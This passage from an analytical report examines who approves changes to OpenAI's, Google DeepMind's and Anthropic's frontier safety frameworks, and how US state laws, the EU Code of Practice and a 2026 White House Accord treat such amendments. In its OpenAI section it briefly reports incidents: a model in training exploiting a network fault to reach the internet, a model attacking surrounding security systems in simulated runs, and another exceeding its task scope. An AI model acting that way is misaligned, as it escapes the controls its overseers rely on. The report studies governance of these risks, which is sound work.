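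OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the new approach in three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When customers get access, OpenAI adds protections against large-scale misuse.

OpenAI also makes safety cases for its models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants rely on similar arguments. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says OpenAI wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases. In September, OpenAI had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it was hard to make them as rigorous for AI as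 for aviation.

Version 2 already calls for a Safeguards Report before the release of a dangerous model, and that report partly overlaps with a safety case. The main change is that OpenAI now expects safety arguments well before a model's release. Two days before the November post, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This also goes beyond what Version 2 requires, since it leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion.

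These changes all appear to make the company more cautious, and OpenAI was right not to wait for a new framework before monitoring dangerous training runs. But management can undo a practice as easily as it introduced it. If OpenAI decided next year that monitoring cost too much, it could monitor fewer models without anyone having to propose an amendment, assess it or explain it in a changelog. Once the monitoring rule is in the framework, OpenAI would have to take at least some of those steps before cutting back.

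The delay also means that when the SSC sees the new text, much of it will probably describe systems that OpenAI has already built and paid for. The committee would have the advantage of months of results when judging whether those systems work, but it would find it harder to argue for a different design.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team introduced the framework in 2023. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Under the FGF, the Head of Preparedness is one of the few people who may propose updates to it.

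*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays an August report by the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects, which the company called streamlining before a sale of shares to the public. Nobody seemed to have lost their job.

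OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, the day it announced the rewrite. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to the article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at the time of that update.

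The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. In the quoted statement, OpenAI did not say whether the leaders share staff, meet as a group or have a common budget, and it did not mention Scandinaro's position. The Financial Times may have described a reorganisation as a closure, or OpenAI may have kept the team's name for a much looser arrangement.

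This matters for amendments because some of the framework's rules connect one risk with another. Version 2 warns that a model with strong hacking abilities that can also work alone for long periods could disable the monitoring OpenAI relies on for every other risk. A leader responsible only for cybersecurity might propose a sensible hacking threshold and miss its effect on the rest of the framework. Constantin worried that no single team now had an overall view. Jain could provide one herself, since the leaders all report to her, but she also speaks for the company on whether its models are ready for release. Proposing a stricter threshold that delayed a product would be harder for her than for a separate team with no part in the launch.

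### The SSC and the decisions of 2026

OpenAI gave only a small group of testers early access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company said a version for general use was coming soon and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

The SSC could reasonably have approved Astra's release on OpenAI's test results or asked for more evidence first. In tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer of protection, and OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the rest. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of simulated runs, while Astra never did.

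OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the pauses on 18 August, the restart of its largest training run on 28 August or the designation of Astra on 1 September. It described all of these as its own decisions.

On 20 September a model in training exploited a network fault and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in response. Eight days after the incident, news broke that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) reports that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

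Explaining the decision, Jain told CNBC that the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it gives to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. She did not attribute the decision to the SSC. In its November post, OpenAI kept the committee in an oversight role and did not credit it with stopping the model.

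The committee may have ordered some of these measures, agreed to them in advance or learned of them afterwards. Its power to stop a release may also have influenced management even if the committee never used it, because executives who expect a refusal have reason to hold a model back themselves. Christiano wrote on 9 September that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the SSC, the board and leadership were taking the risks. He had only just joined, so he could describe their attitude but not what they had done in August.

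The decisions show that OpenAI's management will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. It had strong reasons to do so that autumn, with its failures in the news and governments asking questions, and it may behave differently under less scrutiny. The decisions show almost nothing about how the SSC would treat an amendment. Even if the committee would block a dangerous model, it might let management raise a threshold because the change seemed technical or because the committee lacked the authority to stop it. It might also object strongly to a weaker framework, which would affect every later model, even if it left the August pauses to management.

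## Who approves changes at Google, and how were its revisions made?

None of the four versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) names anyone who must approve a change. Since September 2025, Google has promised that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review each updated version, but it has not identified those bodies. Google describes several internal councils elsewhere, but none has a stated role in amending the framework.

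### The governance text in each version

In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to review it periodically and to publish "substantive revisions as appropriate", but did not assign either task to a particular person or group. Decisions under the framework had no settled procedure either, because Google was still working out which bodies to alert when a model scored high enough in its tests to cause concern.

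Google named its councils only in version 2.0. Google DeepMind (2025) set alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may soon reach a dangerous level of ability. When a model reached one, governance bodies had to approve the company's response plan. Google's examples of these bodies were the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The approval covered only the plan for that model, and Google could choose which council to ask. The AGI Safety Council also had to review the "implementation of the Framework" from time to time, which meant checking how Google carried out its rules, not deciding whether to change them.

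Google added an update procedure in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company first assesses whether the framework is still appropriate and whether staff have followed it, then makes any changes. Bodies that the framework does not name review the new version and the assessment. In the same revision, Google removed the names of all three councils and the rule that they approve response plans.

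Google's wording elsewhere supports reading this review as oversight rather than approval. In version 2.0, it wrote that the councils would have response plans "reviewed and approved", but it did not use that stronger phrase for amendments. However, Google does not always distinguish reviewing from approving. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that a forum both reviews and approves its model launches. The bodies that review the FSF might therefore have a veto that Google has not written down.

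The timing is unclear too. The bodies review "the updated version", which could be a draft or a text that Google has already published.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a governance section of only three sentences. Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. A GovAI researcher's analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), criticizes Google for not explaining who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The same questions apply to amendments to the framework.

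Google has a firm approval rule for releases. If a model has reached one of the framework's main danger thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, based partly on a safety case.

This rule gives limited protection against a bad amendment because the thresholds determine which models need a safety case. Suppose Google raised its threshold for cyberattacks just before finishing a model that would have crossed the old one. Under the new text, the model would fall below every threshold, and Google would treat its severe risks as acceptable without a safety case. The reviewers could still object to the launch, but only on grounds outside the framework.

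### The councils and forums

The Responsibility and Safety Council is a longstanding internal group chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. According to Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety*, the council judges research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, which state in general terms how the company intends to develop AI. It also advises the teams doing the most consequential work.

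Google (2025) gave more detail in a report to the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The council comments on early safety assessments while a model is still in development, and later sees the results of further tests. Its decisions "inform releases", which leaves unclear whether the council can stop one. The OECD also asked when and under what circumstances Google updates its policies. Google listed its principles and frameworks and noted that it had recently updated the FSF, but did not say who had decided on the update.

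Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In an April 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) said the council analyses AGI risks and recommends safety measures, working closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. It is the most obvious body to oversee the framework, because it specialises in AGI safety and used to review how Google implemented the framework. But its general task is to make recommendations, and Google has not mentioned it in the framework since version 3.0.

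Both councils existed before the version of the framework that named them. Belias (2024), Google DeepMind's head of product policy and partnerships, described them in slides from September 2024. At least one also continued after version 3.0 removed their names. Google DeepMind (2025) was still describing the Responsibility and Safety Council's reviews in December 2025, three months after that version, so the names were not removed because that council had closed. Google may have wanted to reorganise its committees without amending the framework, which would be sensible but makes it harder for outsiders to hold anyone responsible.

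Google described two more bodies in its February 2026 progress report. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it is probably all or part of the "governance function" that judges safety cases. Google did not list the forum's members. The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including "technical safety and security priorities".

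The AGI Futures Council is the only one of these bodies that Google describes as including Alphabet directors. Its subject is broad enough to cover a major change to the FSF, and a director who opposed such a change could take it to the full board. But the council only makes recommendations, and Google does not mention the framework among its topics.

The "corporate governance bodies" could also include a committee of Alphabet's board. Google has not limited the phrase to DeepMind, and in versions 3.0 and 3.1 it refers to its own organisation as Google. But none of the four versions mentions Alphabet's board or its committees. Even a committee charter that covered AI safety would not show that the committee approves changes to the framework unless it required the committee's consent to amendments. Directors responsible for a subject can normally ask for information about it, while management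 writes the policy.

### Executives reviewing executives

A council of executives differs from a board committee mainly in what its members can do when they lose an argument. A chief operating officer normally reports to the chief executive. If she opposes an amendment that he wants, she can argue, take the dispute higher or resign. Directors can replace the chief executive, and they don't depend on him for promotion. Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, are even more independent of management.

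Executives may also have a personal interest in the outcome. An operating chief has to keep products on schedule, and a stricter threshold could delay one. She wouldn't necessarily approve a weak framework, though. Legg and King have jobs devoted to safety or responsibility, and their reputations depend partly on how well Google handles it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether such a council accepted an amendment because it was sound or because its members wanted to avoid the consequences of refusing it.

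There is still a good case for internal councils, because the people most able to judge whether a test of cyber abilities measures what it should, or whether a threshold is set at the right level, often work at the company. A board committee would have to rely on their explanations or, like Anthropic's trustees, ask for an outside review.

Internal councils can also act quickly, whereas a committee that meets four times a year could easily still be discussing the previous generation of models. When Google published version 2.0, its general counsel and head of governance, Tom Lue, told Semafor (*Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025) that a different type of capability was emerging. Developers had recently learned to improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it was in use, but most earlier safety work had focused on the first phase of training. Lue also expected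 more AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for users, and argued that safety tests had to evolve with them.

Internal councils also have the advantage of being close to the work. In April 2024 Google moved some of its responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. A council that sees a proposal early can change it before anyone gets attached to the wording, whereas a board usually receives a finished draft and has to accept it or send it back. But early influence leaves little public evidence, so Google's councils could have improved every revision of the framework without outsiders knowing.

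### What changed in each version

Google has revised the FSF three times, loosening some rules and tightening others each time.

| Version | Loosened | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | No threshold for models that can acquire resources and copy themselves; no target interval between tests; weaker wording on halting work | Approved safety case before general release of any model at a misuse threshold; first approach to models that deceive their developers |
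| 3.0, September 2025 | No named councils; no mention of halting development; rivals' weak safeguards can count in favour of a release; vaguer thresholds | Threshold for harmful manipulation; safety cases for some internal uses; yearly updates |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Yearly update becomes a yearly review; narrower duty to reassess new versions of a model; no threshold for models that monitoring cannot control | Lower thresholds for earlier action; more security against insiders; firm rules on misalignment |

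### Version 2.0 and the people behind it

The 2024 framework was a pilot that Google hoped to have running by early 2025. Google aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In version 2.0, it promised only to test its most powerful models "regularly".

Google also weakened its wording on what to do if a model became dangerous before protections were ready. In version 1.0, it wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a CCL without suitable security. In version 2.0, it wrote that its plan "may involve" such a hold. Version 1.0 allowed alternatives to a hold only if they achieved the same result, while version 2.0 left Google free to decide whether a hold was needed at all.

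The new rule on safety cases was a substantial improvement. In 2024 Google had listed a safety case as one of several levels of protection, without deciding which dangers would require one. From February 2025 Google required a safety case for every model that reached a CCL for misuse, and a governance body had to accept the case before general release.

Google presented the revision as strengthening the framework. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), covers the recommended security levels, the new release procedure and the work on deceptive models, but does not mention the weaker wording on holds or the removal of the threshold for self-copying models. Google published the announcement a week before an international AI summit in Paris and gave interviews to accompany it.

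According to the announcement, five employees developed the text under the leadership of nine others, including Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Helen King. Google also thanked Lila Ibrahim and Shane Legg for "substantial contributions".

Both chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council and the leader of the AGI Safety Council helped produce version 2.0. If their councils also reviewed the draft, the people leading the review had worked on it themselves. Other members could still have raised objections, and the chairs may have settled their own during drafting, but an independent review would have needed a different leader.

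### Version 3.0

Google announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post by three of its leaders (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The most prominent change in the post was a new threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI, by contrast, had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework five months earlier. Google called its threshold exploratory and warned that it might change substantially.

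Under version 2.0, only a general release needed an approved safety case. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that had reached the thresholds for AI research. A model that can greatly speed up AI research could be dangerous even before its release, for example if it sabotaged the systems it was helping to build.

Some of Google's thresholds became less exact, although Flynn and colleagues wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that substantially accelerated AI progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In version 3.0, Google dropped that figure and compared substantial acceleration only with "historical rates". It also deleted a threshold for models that could automate attacks on poorly defended organisations. For the remaining cyber threshold, it replaced a tenfold reduction in an attacker's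 costs with "additional expected harm at severe scale".

There is a reasonable argument for these changes, because harm matters most in the end and a tenfold saving on a trivial attack may cause very little of it. But a reviewer can check a cost reduction against test results more easily than an estimate of expected harm, so the new definitions left more to the judgement of whoever applied them. The same revision removed the names of the councils.

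Google also began to consider marginal risk in its decisions on misuse safeguards. When it judges whether a model is safe enough to release, it may now consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker protections. Unlike Anthropic, Google requires no special approval when it relies heavily on this argument. Google did not mention this change in its announcement, or the removal of the sentence about putting development on hold.

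### Version 3.1

Google announced version 3.1 by adding two short paragraphs to the September 2025 post and marking it as updated. The paragraphs describe a new kind of threshold and mention that Google now gives more detail on how it manages risk. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 is the only version without its own press release.

The new thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, sit below the CCLs and are meant to cover harm that is "significant" but not yet "severe". Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human control. A model that reaches either goes through assessment and protection but does not need a safety case. The GovAI analysis supports this earlier action but notes that Google does not explain how it distinguishes significant harm from severe harm.

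Google also raised the security it recommends for models at the misuse thresholds. The old standard was the second of five security levels defined by RAND. The new one adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access. Anthropic had loosened its own standard on insiders in May 2025. Google may still accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers use for similar models.

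Version 3.1 also improved on version 3.0 by removing the words "for example" before the list of conditions under which Google would accept a model's risk. The earlier wording would have allowed Google to accept a model on other grounds.

Google announced this revision more quietly, but the document includes the company's first changelog to describe what changed. Version 3.0 had listed only the dates of earlier versions. The new changelog has six short entries, and several changes that loosen the framework are hard to find in them.

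One change concerns new versions of a model that Google has already assessed. Under version 3.0, from 2025, Google promised a further risk assessment if a new version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, from 2026, the promise applies only if Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 had given that possibility as the explanation for the rule.

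Suppose a new version of Google's Gemini model is much better at chemistry but still seems far from helping anyone build a weapon. The 2025 text called for another assessment, while the 2026 text lets Google skip the full one if it thinks its earlier reasoning still holds. This saves effort on harmless upgrades. However, Google must now judge the danger before deciding whether to investigate fully, though it may run lighter tests to inform that judgment. In the changelog, Google wrote only that it had included "more detail on our risk management process".

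A second loosening affects models that could undermine human control. Version 3.0 described two levels. At the first, automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning might still catch such behavior. At the second, monitoring would no longer be enough, and Google was researching what to do. Google called both levels illustrative and attached no firm rules to them. In version 3.1, it turned the first into a Tracked Capability Level, with regular risk assessments, and deleted the second, more dangerous level. Google explains in the changelog that it combined misalignment with AI research into one category, but readers have to compare the two versions to notice the deletion.

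Google also changed the amendment clause. It had promised to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises to review it that often. The new wording is more sensible, since an annual rewrite for its own sake would achieve little, but it lets Google complete the yearly process without changing anything. The changelog does not list this edit either.

Google does not mention a council approving, delaying or altering any of the three revisions in its announcements or changelog. It credits outside experts, experience with earlier versions and new research. The review clause first appeared in version 3.0, so version 3.1 was the first revision Google made while the clause was in force. The reviewers may have asked for some of the tightening or questioned some of the loosening, but Google has not published their comments.

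### The reorganisation of 2026

Two leadership changes at Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 could affect how Google revises the framework. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, took over as its leader. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he would advise Kavukcuoglu and continue to work with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on AGI.

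Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. According to Darth Sahara's Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), the team assesses Gemini for risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

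The move reverses Google's 2024 aim of bringing such teams closer to the models. In principle, distance from DeepMind could make reviewers more independent, because they would no longer answer to the people whose models they assess. But a lobbying department has to defend the framework to governments, so it might prefer commitments that are easy to keep and rules that do not go beyond the law.

The effect on amendments depends on whether this team helps review them, which Google has not disclosed. Version 3.1 does not name the reviewing bodies, so Google could also move that job from DeepMind to global affairs without amending the framework.

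## What do laws and public agreements require when a framework changes?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large AI developers that make a material change to their safety frameworks to publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers every update and sets a shorter deadline for telling the regulator. None of these rules requires a board, or any other specific person or body, to approve the change.

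| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | What the company publishes or sends | Board approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Material modification | 30 days | New text and a justification, on its website | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice, backed by enforcement powers since August 2026 | Any update | Five business days after the company confirms the update | Full text to the EU's AI Office, with a changelog that gives reasons | Not required |
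| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Material modification | 30 days | New text and a justification, on its website | Not required |
| Illinois' SB 315, framework duties from January 2028 | Material modification | 30 days | New text and a justification, on its website; separately, a yearly audit report | Not required |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | None | Nothing | Not required, though a board committee oversees safety controls |

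### Thirty days to explain

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its framework rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which quotes this passage, notes that the legislature did not define "material modification".

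A framework must also describe how the company revisits and updates it. A company could meet this duty without naming an approver, because the law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) may therefore meet it, even though the framework's section on approval names no approver.

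The deadline most naturally runs from the date of the change. If a company raises its threshold for dangerous cyber abilities on 1 March, it has until 31 March to publish and explain the new threshold. By then, it may have finished training a model that the old threshold would have stopped.

New York first passed a law requiring a "safety and security protocol", then replaced it with a version much closer to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule as California's law. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, but it covers their ownership, addresses and contacts, so raising a danger threshold would not require a new filing.

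Illinois followed in July 2026. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the 30-day rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law's framework rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

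The audit could reveal more about an amendment than a changelog does, because the auditor can see unredacted material and must assess whether the company has given senior safety staff real authority. However, the auditor checks compliance, so if a company weakened a threshold, published the new text on time and gave an honest reason, the auditor would have no breach to report.

All three state laws could still change. Cooley reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, though those laws remain in force unless Congress or the courts act.

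### When a company's own rule becomes law

The state laws let each company choose who approves changes to its framework, but they also require the company to comply with the framework it publishes. If that framework gives the board a veto over amendments, bypassing the board would break the law as well as company policy. In its FGF, OpenAI commits only to presenting material updates to its Safety and Security Committee. If the legal department adopted such an update and never presented it, a state attorney general could treat the omission as a violation.

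This gives companies a reason to keep strict approval rules out of the documents they publish for legal purposes, because promising a board vote creates a legal risk that a vaguer clause would avoid.

The duty to comply also gives companies more reason to amend their frameworks. A company that carries on training when its framework requires a pause breaks the law, but it probably does not if it first deletes that requirement and publishes its reasons within the deadline. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting requirements that no amendment can remove. In May 2026 a New York state senator introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill to set minimum standards for frameworks. It would then matter less who approved a change, since even a unanimous board could not go below those standards.

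Existing laws put some pressure on companies to give honest reasons for a change. New York and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a company justified a looser threshold by citing better science, while internal messages showed that it wanted to protect a launch date. A prosecutor could argue that the published justification was misleading. The company could reply that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, which both laws accept as a defence.

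The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies covered. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the framework rules. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in New York, and California also gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. A lawsuit could still force a company to hand over internal documents about an amendment, which might worry management more than the fine.

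### The EU Code and the management body

The EU's AI Act binds companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

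Signatories to the Code promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, according to its text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must reassess it every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

The rule covers any update, so management can't avoid it by deciding that a change is immaterial. In the earlier example of OpenAI deleting the word "reasonably" from a cyber threshold, the company would have to record and explain the edit. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework and its updates. The public may see less, since the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

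The Code comes closest to an approval rule where it requires a framework to explain how the company determines that an update is "confirmed". The deadline for giving the AI Office access runs from confirmation. The Code lets the company define confirmation, which could be a board vote or the chief executive's signature. A regulator could still ask who confirmed an update and whether the company followed its own procedure.

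A separate commitment requires signatories to assign oversight of risk management to the management body in its supervisory function, or to another suitable independent body such as a council or board. "Supervisory function" is a term from European company law for directors' oversight of executives. In an American company, this would usually fall to the board or one of its committees. The management body in its executive function, meaning the company's top managers, has its own share of responsibility for managing the risks.

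This is a duty to arrange oversight of the whole risk management system. It does not give the supervising directors a veto over the framework's text. Using a council may suit Google, which has several, but senior executives lead both its Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. It is doubtful whether a council led by people who report to the chief executive is independent in the sense the Code intends.

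CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". CSET was assessing the risk management process that companies must carry out around major deployment decisions. For framework amendments, the Code has stricter rules on disclosure to the regulator than the American laws do, but it is nearly as permissive about who decides.

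### One document for the law, another for the company

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. On its transparency page, Anthropic describes the FCF as its compliance framework for that law and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "remains our voluntary safety policy". The RSP sets out what the company considers good practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI made a similar division five months later, when it published the FGF alongside the Preparedness Framework.

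| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First published | December 2025 | September 2023 |
| Purpose | Compliance with SB 53 and other regulations | Anthropic's voluntary policy and a model for the industry |
| Weapons risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyber offence | Covered | No threshold |
| Loss of control | Sabotage and loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
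| Harmful manipulation | Covered | Not covered |
| Automated research | Not among the listed risks | Covered |
| Material change under SB 53 | New text and reasons within 30 days | No such duty, if Anthropic's division holds |

The comparison helps explain some of what Anthropic removed from the RSP in version 3.0. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from this voluntary policy, but the FCF, which has legal force, already covered them. Anthropic did not give this as its reason for the removal.

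Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 of the RSP, but automated research is not among the risks it lists for the FCF. Under Anthropic's division of the two documents, SB 53 therefore did not require the company to justify these changes, which were some of the most important amendments of the year. Anthropic published its reasons anyway. Under the same division, it could also delete the commitment to pause without a legal duty to explain why.

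Anthropic's strictest approval rule requires its board to approve changes to the RSP, which has weaker legal status than the FCF. The rule does not cover the FCF, and Anthropic's description of the FCF does not name an approver. If management changed the RSP without a board vote, the directors could discipline the executives responsible, but California would probably have no claim that the company had broken its statutory framework.

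A prosecutor could challenge this division, because New York defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP well. But the law requires each developer to publish "a frontier AI framework", which suggests that one document is enough and that the company may choose which. The company's reading seems more natural, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

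A change to a voluntary policy may also have legal consequences if the statutory document relies on that policy. OpenAI's FGF refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, it would change the procedure the FGF describes but not the FGF's text. Whether this counted as a material modification would depend on how much the FGF relies on the appendix.

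The ban on misleading statements applies more clearly, because in New York it covers everything a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk. A company that deleted a safeguard from its voluntary policy but continued to advertise it could be liable. The company could meet this duty by being honest about the change, without asking a board or waiting for comments.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If they could be fined for breaking every ambitious promise, they would make fewer promises, and a voluntary policy can be specific about future dangers that no law yet covers. But many of the promises Anthropic and OpenAI are best known for are in their voluntary policies, and a reader who sees that SB 53 makes frameworks binding may wrongly assume that those promises are binding too.

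Google's Frontier Safety Framework includes clauses close to the EU Code's wording. If Google also relies on the framework to comply with California law, the 30-day rule applied to version 3.1 when the company published it in April 2026. In that case, the six short entries in the changelog may not be enough. They don't mention that the new version narrows the duty to reassess improved models, which a regulator could reasonably call a material change.

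### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth layer is "an independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The committee will oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

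The quoted commitments do not mention safety frameworks or amendments. A committee with this role could ask why management wanted to weaken a rule, but the Accord does not give it a vote on the change. The auditors will check whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how the controls are intended to operate. If management lowered the standard for a safeguard, an auditor could still find that the safeguard met it.

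Even so, the promise of an independent committee could lead to a change at Google, which has named no board committee with a role in its framework. Its AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet directors but also senior managers, so it does not fit the description of an independent committee well. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee with no executives on it. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee, but it belongs to the Foundation's board, not the board of the company that builds the models.

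The Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. It also can't be enforced. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the approach as corporate self-policing. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. Until then, a company that never set up its committee would face embarrassment but no penalty under the Accord.

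### Enforcement so far

No regulator is known to have acted against a company over an amendment to its framework. Cases have had little time to arise, since the rules in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect and the Commission gained its powers only in August.

The closest dispute was over whether OpenAI had complied with its existing framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected that interpretation but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had used the safety report published with the model to clarify what the framework meant.

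That clarification narrowed the cases in which OpenAI thought the extra safeguards were necessary. Editing the framework to make the same change might have counted as a material modification and required a published justification, but OpenAI presented the change as an interpretation and left the text alone. It published the explanation in a report about a single model, where someone tracking changes to the framework could easily miss it.

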